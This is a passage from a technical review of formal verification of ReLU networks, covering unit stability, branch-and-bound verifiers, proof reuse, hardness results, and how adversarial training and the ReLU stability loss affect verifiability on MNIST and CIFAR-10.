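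Duong and colleagues tested the method on 51 hard MNIST problems, with a 900-second limit for each. They also added parallel search, which works on many branches at once, and restarts, which abandon an unpromising order of splits but keep what the solver has learned.

| Verifier | Problems solved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| With stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| With parallel search | 14 | 713 |
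| With parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| With parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| With all three | 48 | 330 |

Three changes together raised the number of problems solved from 4 to 48. Stabilisation alone added only two, but it added 24 when combined with parallel search. Duong and colleagues attribute this to stabilisation making the search tree narrower, so that a parallel search covers more of it at each step. Stabilisation was most effective early in the search, when settling a unit removes the most later cases.

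The choice of problems favoured VeriStable somewhat, because Duong and colleagues had excluded any problem that α,β-CROWN or another leading verifier could solve in 200 seconds. On the established benchmarks in the same study, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN each proved 392 properties.

VeriStable gets tighter bounds by calling an optimisation solver, which takes extra computation. Most branch-and-bound verifiers avoid this by keeping the bounds on hidden units fixed during the search, which can waste a split. Suppose the verifier in the three-unit example had split unit 3 first. With the original bounds on units 1 and 2, both new cases would still have a margin bound of −1.25. Recomputing those bounds would shrink the two units' ranges to [−2, 1] in one case and [−1, 2] in the other. This would improve the margin bounds to −0.08 and −0.42, even though no further unit had become stable.

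Zhou and colleagues' method, Clip-and-Verify, gets much of this benefit with little computation. CROWN has already computed a linear lower bound on each unit's pre-activation in terms of the input. In a branch where the unit is off, its pre-activation cannot be positive, so any input that makes the lower bound positive is ruled out. Clip-and-Verify can shrink the input set to the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs, or use the new constraint directly to tighten the bounds on selected units. With a single constraint, the direct calculation needs only a sort and a few sums.

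Their worked example has two inputs, $x_1$ in [−1, 2] and $x_2$ in [−2, 1], and two hidden units with pre-activations

$$\hat z_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6, \qquad \hat z_2 = 5x_1 - x_2 - 7 .$$

These range over [−2, 22] and [−13, 5], so both units are unstable. If the first is off, then $7x_2 \ge x_1 + 6$, which is possible only if $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \ge 5/7$. Over that smaller box, $\hat z_2$ is at most about −2.7, so the second unit is stably inactive and needs no split of its own in this branch. The direct calculation gives the exact maximum, −3.

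The gains vary between networks. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, adding Clip-and-Verify to β-CROWN cut the average number of subproblems from 12,621 to 1,037 and the average time from 5.26 to 1.35 seconds. The share of images proved robust stayed at 45.5%. On another CIFAR-10 network, the number of subproblems fell from 6,109 to 4,462, but the time rose from 4.00 to 4.24 seconds. The share proved robust rose from 42% to 43%. Zhou and colleagues' largest reduction, 96%, came from a benchmark on which the verifier splits the input range instead of the ReLUs.

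Tighter bounds also shrink the triangles of units that remain unstable, so these gains do not come only from stabilising units. Fewer subproblems do not always make a proof faster, either. When Zhou and colleagues tightened the bounds of every unstable unit in the second network, the search needed only 1,882 subproblems, but the average time rose to 8.23 seconds.

### Reusing a proof

A verifier could also save time by reusing part of one proof in the next. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied this idea for incomplete verifiers. Their method stores a template, a box of values at some hidden layer that the verifier has already proved to lead to the right class. For a new perturbation set, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer. If the bounds fit inside the template, the proof is done and the verifier can skip the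 remaining layers.

Unstable units limit how many perturbation sets one template can cover. If a unit's bounds straddle zero for one set, any bounds that contain them also straddle zero, so a template must treat a unit as unstable if it is unstable in any set the template covers. Suppose a layer has 200 units and ten perturbation sets each make 20 of them unstable. If the same 20 units are unstable in every set, a shared template has only 20 unstable units. If no two sets share an unstable unit, all 200 are unstable in the template, and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything.

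Das and colleagues measured this overlap on networks with seven layers of 200 units. The perturbation sets all surrounded the same image, and most allowed arbitrary changes to a few chosen pixels. In the first layer, the unstable units usually differed from set to set, and few sets fitted a template. In later layers, the overlap was greater and more sets fitted a template. In CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary or adversarial training, many early-layer units were stable across most of the sets. Few sets fitted a template despite this overlap, because the bounds still differed too much in position and width.

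Reusing templates at two fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks, but up to 14% slower on others, where checking for matches took more time than the matches saved. Das and colleagues' tool first samples 200 perturbation sets, then selects where to use templates, if anywhere. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as reusing templates at the two fixed layers.

Sharing proofs between different images would presumably be even harder. A template covering both a 7 and a 1 would have to treat a unit as unstable if it is stably active around the 7 and stably inactive around the 1. Das and colleagues observed no such conflicts among the perturbation sets around a single image.

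### Worst-case hardness

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Duong and colleagues credit this theorem to Katz, Barrett and colleagues' 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex. Checking a proposed adversarial example takes only one run of the network. But an algorithm that could always decide quickly whether one exists could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

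Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction that shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Each clause becomes four ReLUs in a single hidden layer:

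- Three of the units correspond to the clause's three terms. Each contributes 1/3 to the output if its term is true and nothing if it is false.
- The fourth subtracts the excess when more than one term is true, so that a satisfied clause contributes exactly 1/3 in total.

Rounding inputs between 0 and 1 to the nearer end never lowers the output, so some input made up only of 0s and 1s reaches the maximum. With $m$ clauses, that maximum is $m/3$ if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and less otherwise. A verifier that can decide whether the output reaches $m/3$ can therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable. If each clause involves three different variables, all $4m$ units are unstable over the input box, so bounds computed at the start remove none of the cases.

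Soltanalian proved that exact verification of such networks can stay hard even when a little random noise keeps their weights from lining up exactly. By contrast, the simplex method for linear programming can be very slow on specially built problems but is fast on average once noise is added to them. Soltanalian's proof uses formulas that are either fully satisfiable or at most 90% satisfiable, which are still NP-hard to tell apart. The largest outputs in the two cases differ by at least $m/30$, so the difference grows in proportion to the size of the network.

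Soltanalian then adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, which originally lie between −1 and 1. The noise has a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005. Its combined effect also grows with $m$, but too slowly to close the gap, and the right answer stays the same with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$. A verifier with polynomial expected running time on every noisy network would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which is also widely believed impossible.

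Both theorems are worst-case results. Under the standard assumptions, they imply that no exact verifier is fast on every network, so a verifier that performs well on today's benchmarks may still fail badly on a new one. They do not imply that trained networks are among the hard cases. Soltanalian notes that the noise theorem does not predict running times on trained networks or rule out polynomial-time algorithms when the number of unstable units is bounded.

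The $2^U$ limit already provides such an algorithm, because $n$ linear programs per rival class are enough when a network with $n$ ReLUs has at most $\log_2 n$ undecided units. For the small MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, that is at most 12 undecided units, about a tenth of the 121 in the certified-trained copy. Tjeng and colleagues' solver was still fast on that copy because good bounds let it discard nearly all the cases. At realistic values of $U$, reducing the number of unstable units speeds up verification only to the extent that it helps the bounds eliminate cases.

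## How adversarial training affects stability

The adversarial training loss depends only on the network's outputs at the perturbed images that PGD finds, so it contains no term for stability. Tjeng and colleagues nevertheless believed that the need to withstand perturbations makes more hidden units provably stable. Xiao and colleagues proposed that adversarial training could make a network easier to verify by favouring sparse weights, meaning that many are zero or nearly zero. Their argument starts from a linear classifier, where the algebra is exact.

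### The ℓ1 norm in a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier predicts a label $y$, either $1$ or $-1$, from the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. Its margin is $y(w \cdot x + b)$. As with the pre-activation of a first-layer unit, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which can be large because it adds up over all the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% under this attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

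They used logistic regression, whose loss is $\zeta(-\text{margin})$ with $\zeta(t) = \log(1 + e^t)$. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average over the training images of

$$\zeta\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big),$$

whereas ℓ1 regularisation, a standard way to obtain sparse weights, minimises the average of

$$\zeta\big(-y(w \cdot x + b)\big) + \lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

Adversarial training is similar to ℓ1 regularisation, although Xiao and colleagues call the two equivalent. Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out that adversarial training puts the ℓ1 norm inside the loss, where its effect fades once the classifier is confident. If $s$ is the margin that remains after the worst perturbation, an image pushes each nonzero weight towards zero with strength $\epsilon/(1 + e^s)$. This is 0.5ε when $s = 0$, 0.047ε when $s = 3$ and 0.0025ε when $s = 6$. ℓ1 regularisation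 always pushes with strength λ.

Adversarial training does not necessarily keep the norm small. If every training image has a positive margin after the attack, doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss, although it also doubles $\|w\|_1$. The size of the margin relative to the norm is therefore what matters.

Adversarial training can still produce sparse weights, because the data's contribution to each weight's gradient shrinks at the same rate as the penalty's. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that a pixel has zero weight at the optimum if its average brightness differs by less than 2ε between the two classes, where the averages count images with small margins more heavily. An attacker could erase such a difference by brightening the pixel in one class and darkening it in the other. With ℓ1 regularisation, the data's contribution shrinks as the classifier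 becomes confident but the penalty's does not, so even informative pixels can end up with zero weight.

With more than two classes, the gap between the logits of classes $y$ and $c$ falls by $\epsilon\|w_y - w_c\|_1$. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the ℓ1 norm of the weight matrix but not these gaps, so the two penalties measure different quantities as well as fading differently. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that ℓ1 regularisation treats each class's output as if an attacker could perturb it separately, and they expected it to overestimate the possible damage even more in a deep network. When they trained deep networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%.

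*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) disputes that a fading penalty is an advantage, arguing that a penalty outside the loss works well if its coefficient is carefully tuned. Whichever method gives the better classifier, adding an ℓ1 penalty to adversarial training has an effect that adversarial training alone does not.

### From sparse weights to stable units

A first-layer unit is stable when $|w \cdot x + b| \ge \epsilon\|w\|_1$, so a smaller norm helps only if the pre-activation does not shrink in proportion. For example, suppose a unit has ten input pixels and a bias of −0.68, and ε is 0.1. Two of the pixels have brightness 0.8 and weight 0.5. The other eight have brightness 0.5, four with weight 0.05 and four with weight −0.05, so their contributions cancel.

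| Change to the unit | Pre-activation at $x$ | $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ | Range | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.02 to 0.26 | Unstable |
| Halve the weights and the bias | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.13 | Unstable |
| Delete the eight small weights | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.22 | Stably active |
| Halve the weights, keep the bias | −0.28 | 0.07 | −0.35 to −0.21 | Stably inactive |
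| Raise the bias by 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.31 | Stably active |

Shrinking the weights and bias by the same factor doesn't change whether a unit is stable. Deleting the small weights helps because they add to the unit's sensitivity without contributing to its pre-activation at $x$. The same is true of any weight on a black pixel, and most MNIST pixels are black. Deleting a weight on a bright pixel also changes the pre-activation, possibly moving it towards zero, so sparsity can make a unit more or less stable. Halving the weights but keeping the bias makes this unit stable, but only by making it inactive for every allowed perturbation.

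### Hidden units in a deep network

In a deep network, adversarial training constrains hidden units less, because the loss depends on them only through the logits. Suppose an image has a margin of 5, and an unstable unit's output varies between 0 and 0.2 over the perturbation set. If the unit contributes to the margin with a weight of 0.5, this variation can change the margin by at most 0.1. The loss is already close to zero at such a large margin, so training does almost nothing to stop the unit from switching between active and inactive, but a verifier must still account for both states.

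An unstable unit can even be better for robustness than a stable one. If a unit's pre-activation ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, its output ranges from 0 to 0.2. Raising its bias by 0.2 makes it stably active, but its output then ranges from 0 to 0.4, so it passes on twice as much of the perturbation. Lowering the bias by 0.2 makes it stably inactive and blocks the perturbation. This suggests that adversarial training should mostly create inactive units, but the evidence is mixed. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' two adversarially trained networks, an average of 257 units were provably inactive and 87 provably active. In the other, 875 were inactive and 3,383 active.

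Where no unit switches between active and inactive, the logits are a linear function of the input. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that a version of PGD training is equivalent to penalising the largest factor by which this linear function can magnify a perturbation. Their linear approximation is exact only while every unit keeps its state, so the result explains how training reduces a network's sensitivity when its units are stable, but not why they would become stable.

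Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied linear regions, the pieces of input space on which a network is a single linear function. They proved that the density of these regions around the data gives an upper bound on how much the network's output varies there, so a low density implies little variation. Showing that adversarial training creates stable units would require the converse, that little variation implies a low density. This is false in general, because the output can change very little across many regions.

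### The first counts and the ℓ1 penalty

Tjeng and colleagues counted provably stable units in several MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The table gives averages per test image. The small convolutional network is the one described earlier.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Not provably stable | Provably stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Adversarial, with ℓ1 penalty | 4,804 | 545.90 | 88.6% |
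| Fully connected, two hidden layers | Adversarial, with ℓ1 penalty | 400 | 55.21 | 86.2% |
| Small convolutional | Certified, linear relaxation | 4,804 | 121.18 | 97.5% |
| Large convolutional | Certified, linear relaxation | 48,064 | 311.96 | 99.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | Certified, semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 297.66 | 40.5% |

Of the three networks tested at varying ε, only the small one from certified training showed a sudden jump in the number of units that could not be proved stable. The jump came once ε passed 0.102, just beyond the training radius of 0.1. Many units' bounds must therefore stop just short of zero at ε = 0.1, as one would expect if training had fitted the bounds to that radius. One of the other two was the adversarially trained fully connected network, but its training attacks had used ε = 0.15, so there was little reason to expect a jump near 0.1.

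Tjeng and colleagues concluded from the fully connected network that adversarial training alone is enough to significantly increase the number of provably stable units. Their experiment cannot show this because they trained both adversarial networks with an ℓ1 penalty, which applied to every layer of the convolutional network and the first layer of the fully connected one. They also had no count for a comparable network with ordinary training, so the size of any increase is unknown.

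Xiao and colleagues later separated the effects of adversarial training and an ℓ1 penalty, using the small convolutional architecture and the same ε. Adversarial training alone left an average of 1,517.9 units that the verifier could not prove stable, or 32% of the total. Adding the penalty reduced this to 505.3, or 11%. The first average covers only the first 100 test images and the second covers all 10,000, but differences between the images are unlikely to explain a threefold gap. Accuracy under PGD attack hardly changed, at 95.04% without the penalty and 95.25% with it.

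Tjeng and colleagues' count of 545.90 for their convolutional network is close to the figure with the ℓ1 penalty and far from the figure without it, so much of the stability they credited to adversarial training probably came from the penalty. The size of the penalty's effect also suggests that it is not equivalent to adversarial training, since a penalty that only repeated the effect of adversarial training would presumably have changed the count much less. When Xiao and colleagues then set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero, the count fell only to 502.7, so zeros in the weight matrix do not seem to be what matters most.

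Xiao and colleagues did not test an ordinarily trained network either. Their experiment shows that the ℓ1 penalty creates many stable units, but it does not show whether 1,517.9 is already an improvement on ordinary training.

### Ordinary and adversarial training compared

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) makes the comparison missing from earlier work. It states that adversarial training typically makes networks more complex and does not improve their verifiability, but its own measurements mostly contradict this.

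Liu and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 networks in the ordinary way, then continued training a copy of each with PGD at ε = 2/255. Each pair therefore shares an architecture and a starting point, and they describe no ℓ1 penalty. They ran α,β-CROWN on 200 test images with a limit of 180 seconds per image. The average times below exclude images for which the verifier found an adversarial example, and they include a little overhead beyond the limit.

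| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Provably stable units | Images proved robust | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 77.6% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 178.4 |
| Small | Adversarial | 69.6% | 50.8% | 39.5% | 63.8 |
| Medium | Ordinary | 80.6% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 181.0 |
| Medium | Adversarial | 74.4% | 39.4% | 28.5% | 103.1 |
| Large | Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 184.1 |
| Large | Adversarial | 77.8% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 177.2 |

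Adversarial training greatly increased the share of provably stable units in all three networks. The number of proofs also rose, but this is harder to interpret because the ordinary networks were robust on few images, so few proofs were possible for them. Verification times are more informative, and on images without a known adversarial example they became much shorter for the small and medium networks.

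Liu and colleagues' statement is close to the truth for the large network. Adversarial training made many of its roughly 62,000 ReLUs stable, but more than 50,000 (83%) remained not provably stable. That was far too many for the verifier, which still timed out on almost every proof it attempted.

A larger training radius seems to strengthen the effect. Liu and colleagues also trained the same three architectures adversarially at ε = 8/255. When tested at 2/255, 76.2%, 69.6% and 42.3% of their units were provably stable, compared with 50.8%, 39.4% and 17.0% for the networks trained at 2/255. The training schedules also differed, so the radius may not be the only cause. The networks trained at 8/255 were less accurate on unaltered images.

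These gains do not last up to the radius used in training. For the small network trained at 8/255, the provably stable share fell from 76.2% at 2/255 to 40.0% at 4/255, 15.9% at 6/255 and 5.8% at 8/255. For the large network, it was already 2.8% at 4/255. The certified network that Tjeng and colleagues examined kept nearly all its units stable up to its training radius, and the number of unstable units jumped only beyond that point. This difference makes sense because certified training minimises bounds at a particular radius, while PGD training only requires correct outputs at that radius.

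Liu and colleagues measured provable stability, so part of the gain may have come from tighter bounds rather than from fewer units switching. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) avoided this problem by sampling. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, they applied 50 random perturbations to each image and counted the units that switched at least once, which gives a lower bound on the number of unstable units. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with ordinary training had the highest share of unstable units, and adversarial training greatly reduced that share.

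The ℓ1 penalty also confounds this comparison. Mao and colleagues tuned the penalty for each training method, using coefficients between 0.000001 and 0.00002 for the PGD networks. It applied to the weights but not the biases, so it could have created stable units itself. Mao and colleagues list no coefficient for the ordinary networks, so those networks may not have had the same penalty.

Random sampling can also miss many unstable units. If a unit gives equal weight to $n$ pixels, the worst perturbation moves its pre-activation in proportion to $n$, but random noise typically moves it in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. For 784 pixels, 50 random samples would cover only a few per cent of the true range. The problem is smaller for convolutional units in early layers, which take input from far fewer pixels. Mao and colleagues found that sampling came close to the interval upper bounds for networks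 trained with certified methods, but this does not show that it works as well for adversarially trained networks.

Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that adversarial training creates stable units. An ℓ1 penalty may have affected Mao and colleagues' counts, but Liu and colleagues' comparison apparently involved no such penalty. That comparison depends on the verifier's bounds, but Mao and colleagues' counts do not. Neither study is evidence that the added stability is enough to make large networks verifiable. Mao and colleagues' networks had more than 10 million parameters, and their verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, proved none of the first ten images robust for any of the PGD networks.

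### Local linearity and linear regions

If every hidden unit is stable over a perturbation set, the logits are exactly linear there. Several studies have found that adversarial training makes networks more nearly linear around the data, which is indirect evidence of greater stability. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation,

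$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\delta} \left| \ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x) \right| ,$$

where δ ranges over the allowed perturbations. The gap shrank as the attacks used in training became stronger. There is a good reason for robust networks to have a small gap, since for every allowed δ

$$|\ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x) .$$

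A flat, nearly linear loss cannot rise much under attack. Adversarial training also makes the loss more linear on ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports an average linearity error, measured with random perturbations, of 0.00355 after ordinary training and 0.0000082 after adversarial training.

However, the loss can be nearly linear even when units are unstable. For example, $\max(z, 0) - \max(-z, 0)$ equals $z$ everywhere, so two units can both switch at zero while their combined output stays linear. The loss can also look linear when the network is confident, because the loss is then almost flat.

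Counting linear regions gives more direct evidence. Along a straight line through input space, a ReLU network is a series of linear pieces, and at least one unit switches on or off where two pieces meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computes these pieces exactly. For the same change in input, networks trained with PGD had fewer pieces than ordinary networks, and those trained with DiffAI, an early form of certified training, had fewer still. The largest reduction was fivefold.

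A few lines cover very little of a perturbation set, so a unit that never switches along them may still be unstable. The study also doesn't establish whether having fewer pieces makes a network more robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or something else in the training causes both.

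## The ReLU stability loss and its measured effects

Adversarial training makes some units stable, but only as a side effect. Xiao and colleagues added a term to the training objective, the ReLU stability loss (RS loss), that directly penalises units whose bounds straddle zero. They measured its effect on verification time, provable accuracy and ordinary accuracy.

### The loss and its gradient

For a unit with bounds $l$ and $u$, the product $\mathrm{sign}(u)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(l)$ is 1 if the unit is provably stable and −1 if it is not, so maximising the sum of these products over all units would maximise the number of stable ones. Gradient descent can't do this because the derivative of the product is zero except where a bound crosses zero, and there it does not exist. For example, if $l = -1$ and $u = 0.5$, lowering $u$ to 0.4 brings the unit closer to stability but leaves the product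 at −1.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the product with a smooth function,

$$F(u, l) = -\tanh(1 + ul) .$$

Since tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, $F$ is close to 1 for a very unstable unit and close to −1 for a firmly stable one. The RS loss is the sum of $F$ over the hidden units, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in \mathrm{Adv}(x)} L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} F(\hat u_{ij}, \hat l_{ij}) \right]$$

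plus the ℓ1 penalty. The weight λ is the same for every unit. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which uses only matrix products and ReLUs, so backpropagation can differentiate it in the same way as the network itself.

The derivatives with respect to the two bounds are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial l} = -u\,\mathrm{sech}^2(1 + ul), \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial u} = -l\,\mathrm{sech}^2(1 + ul), \qquad \mathrm{sech}^2 t = 1 - \tanh^2 t .$$

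Training moves each bound in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative.

| $l$ | $u$ | RS loss | Derivative in $l$ | Derivative in $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.46 | −0.39 | 0.79 |
| −5 | 5 | 1.00 | $-3 \times 10^{-20}$ | $3 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| 1 | 2 | −0.995 | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| −0.1 | 5 | −0.46 | −3.9 | 0.079 |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.76 | −0.021 | 0.021 |

In the first row, training raises $l$ and lowers $u$. The loss's derivative is twice as large in magnitude for $u$, which is nearer to zero. Changing the unit's bias shifts both bounds equally, so the derivative with respect to the bias is the sum of the derivatives with respect to $l$ and $u$, 0.39. This is positive, so training lowers the bias and moves the unit towards being stably inactive, the closer of the two stable states.

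The RS loss has almost no effect on the second unit, even though that unit is as far from stable as its width allows. In the single-precision arithmetic common in training, tanh(−24) rounds to −1 and the derivative is exactly zero. The loss pushes the third unit, which is already stable, slightly further from zero. It pushes a barely stable unit harder, with a derivative in $l$ of −0.36 at $l = 0.1$ and $u = 1$. The extra distance from zero leaves some room for error on new images.

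### Which units the loss can stabilise

The factor $\mathrm{sech}^2(1 + ul)$ equals 1 when $ul = -1$, but only 0.07 when $ul = -3$ and 0.001 when $ul = -5$. The RS loss therefore acts mainly on units that have narrow bounds or one bound close to zero. The fourth unit in the table has a wide range, but it gets the strongest push because it is active over almost all of that range. A unit with wide bounds on both sides of zero can become stable only after something else narrows them, such as the ℓ1 penalty or greater stability in earlier layers.

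The loss also depends on the scale of the bounds, although stability doesn't. Dividing both bounds of the second unit by 100 gives the fifth unit, which is still unstable, yet the loss falls from 1.00 to −0.76. Training can therefore reduce the RS loss somewhat just by shrinking pre-activations. Shrinking them can't take an unstable unit's loss below $-\tanh(1) \approx -0.76$, because only stable units have lower values.

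Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, compared the RS loss with a simpler penalty, the distance from zero to the nearer bound. The slope of that penalty is the same however unstable a unit is. Tsay trained small networks to approximate mathematical functions and computed bounds over the whole input range. For one function and networks of 75 hidden units, the distance penalty reduced the average number of unstable units from 75.0 to 34.9, while the RS loss at the same weight reduced it only to 73.7.

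Tsay suggests that the RS loss did worse because its gradient is weaker, which fits the calculation above. But bounds over a whole input range are much wider than bounds around one image, so the gradient was probably weaker in this test than in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

### The training recipe

For each dataset and each ε, Xiao and colleagues trained a control network and a second network that differed only in its use of the RS loss. Both had the small convolutional architecture described earlier. The radius for PGD training started at 0.01, rose to ε over the first half of training, and then stayed there. Training lasted 70 epochs on MNIST and 250 on CIFAR-10.

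Xiao and colleagues set the ℓ1 coefficient to 0.00002 on MNIST and 0.00001 on CIFAR-10, the largest values that did not hurt test accuracy. For the RS loss, they searched over weights and settled on values between 0.0001 and 0.00012 on MNIST and between 0.001 and 0.002 on CIFAR-10. At a weight of 0.00012, turning one very unstable unit into a firmly stable one lowers the training objective by only 0.00024. The networks with the RS loss used improved interval arithmetic, which needs so much memory that the researchers had to cut the CIFAR-10 batch size from 128 images to 16. To save time on CIFAR-10, they turned on the RS loss only for the last fifth of training.

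The instructions in *Code for Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019) include a post-processing step between training and verification. This step presumably includes pruning very small weights and ReLU pruning, which removes units that rarely switch.

Xiao and colleagues counted the training images that turned each unit on. If fewer than 10% did, they replaced the unit's output with zero. If fewer than 10% turned it off, they replaced the ReLU with the identity function, which passes on its input unchanged. Either way, a verifier no longer has to check two states for the unit, even around images where it used to switch between them.

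ReLU pruning can change the network's answers, since a unit that is on for 8% of images may matter for those images. The proofs remain valid because the verifier checks the pruned network. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, ReLU pruning removed almost half of the remaining unstable units and lowered test accuracy by only 0.05 points.

For verification, they used Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer program with the commercial solver Gurobi, on eight cores of 2.2 GHz Intel Xeon processors. The limit of 120 seconds per image apparently applied only to solving the program, since building it took longer than that for some networks. The solve times below are averages that count each timeout as 120 seconds.

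### Results on the small network

The table shows the effect of adding each step in turn on MNIST at ε = 0.1. It starts with the adversarially trained network on which the verifier had proved only 19% of images robust.

| Step added | Test accuracy | Not provably stable | Provable accuracy | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 99.00% | 505.3 | 82.17% | 21.99 |
| Small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 502.7 | 89.13% | 11.71 |
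| ReLU pruning (control) | 98.94% | 278.2 | 91.58% | 6.43 |
| RS loss | 98.68% | 101.0 | 94.33% | 0.49 |

The RS loss made solving 13 times as fast and lowered test accuracy by 0.26 points. Building the program took another 9.61 seconds for the control and 4.98 with the RS loss, so the total time per image fell from about 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, roughly a threefold speedup. The factor of 13 also depends on the time limit, because timeouts account for more than half of the control's average solve time. A longer limit could only have raised that average.

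Increasing the weight on the RS loss makes solving faster but lowers test accuracy more. At a weight of 0.0005, about four times the chosen value, the network had 16% as many unstable units as the control, solving was 65 times as fast, and test accuracy was 1.00 percentage point lower.

The next table compares the control with the RS loss network at every ε that Xiao and colleagues tested. Each cell lists the control first.

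| Setting | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Provable accuracy (%) | Not provably stable | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 95.12 → 95.13 | 91.58 → 94.33 | 278.2 → 101.0 | 6.43 → 0.49 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 93.14 → 93.14 | 86.45 → 89.79 | 198.3 → 108.4 | 9.41 → 1.13 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 91.64 → 92.05 | 77.99 → 80.68 | 160.9 → 101.5 | 11.80 → 2.78 |
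| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 51.58 → 49.92 | 45.53 → 45.93 | 360.0 → 234.3 | 21.75 → 13.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 31.28 → 26.78 | 7.09 → 20.27 | 665.9 → 54.2 | 82.91 → 22.33 |

Xiao and colleagues report a speedup of 4 to 13 times on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the speedup was 1.6 times at 2/255 and 3.7 times at 8/255, and accuracy fell much more than on MNIST. They suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable units than an MNIST one. This is plausible, but they had only two CIFAR-10 settings and a small network that was not very accurate to begin with.

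The number of unstable units did not always fall in every layer. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it fell by more than half in each of the three hidden layers. At ε = 0.2, it rose in the first layer, from 17.5 to 29.9. The total still fell because the second layer, which had by far the most unstable units, went from 143.0 to 54.5.

The bounds used in training also mattered. When Xiao and colleagues trained with plain interval arithmetic, MNIST provable accuracy at ε = 0.1 was almost unchanged at 94.32%. But at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, these networks had more unstable units than the controls and lower provable accuracy (85.54% and 76.70%). One possible reason is that plain intervals are wider, so more units fall where the loss has almost no gradient, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain intervals gave a milder trade-off between test accuracy (46.19%) and provable accuracy (18.90%).

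### How provable accuracy can rise while robustness falls

The largest gain in provable accuracy was on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it nearly tripled. Accuracy under PGD attack fell, which suggests that the network became less robust. The verifier's results show how provable accuracy could still rise.

| Outcome on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Control | With RS loss |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 7.09% | 20.27% |
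| Timed out | 26.37% | 2.47% |
| Misclassified, or adversarial example found | 66.54% | 77.26% |

With the RS loss, the share of images on which verification timed out fell by 23.9 points, and the share on which the network was known to fail rose by 10.7 points. Provable accuracy rose by the difference, 13.2 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to faster verification.

The true robust accuracy of the RS loss network is between 20.27% and 22.74%. The control's is between 7.09%, its provable accuracy, and 31.28%, its accuracy under PGD attack. The bounds for the RS loss network imply that PGD missed adversarial examples on 4.0% to 6.5% of images. If PGD missed as many for the control, the control's true robust accuracy was about 25% to 27%, and the RS loss lowered robustness by several percentage points. For the control to be no more robust than the RS loss network, PGD must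 have missed adversarial examples for the control on at least 8.5% of images, which is possible but more than it missed for the RS loss network.

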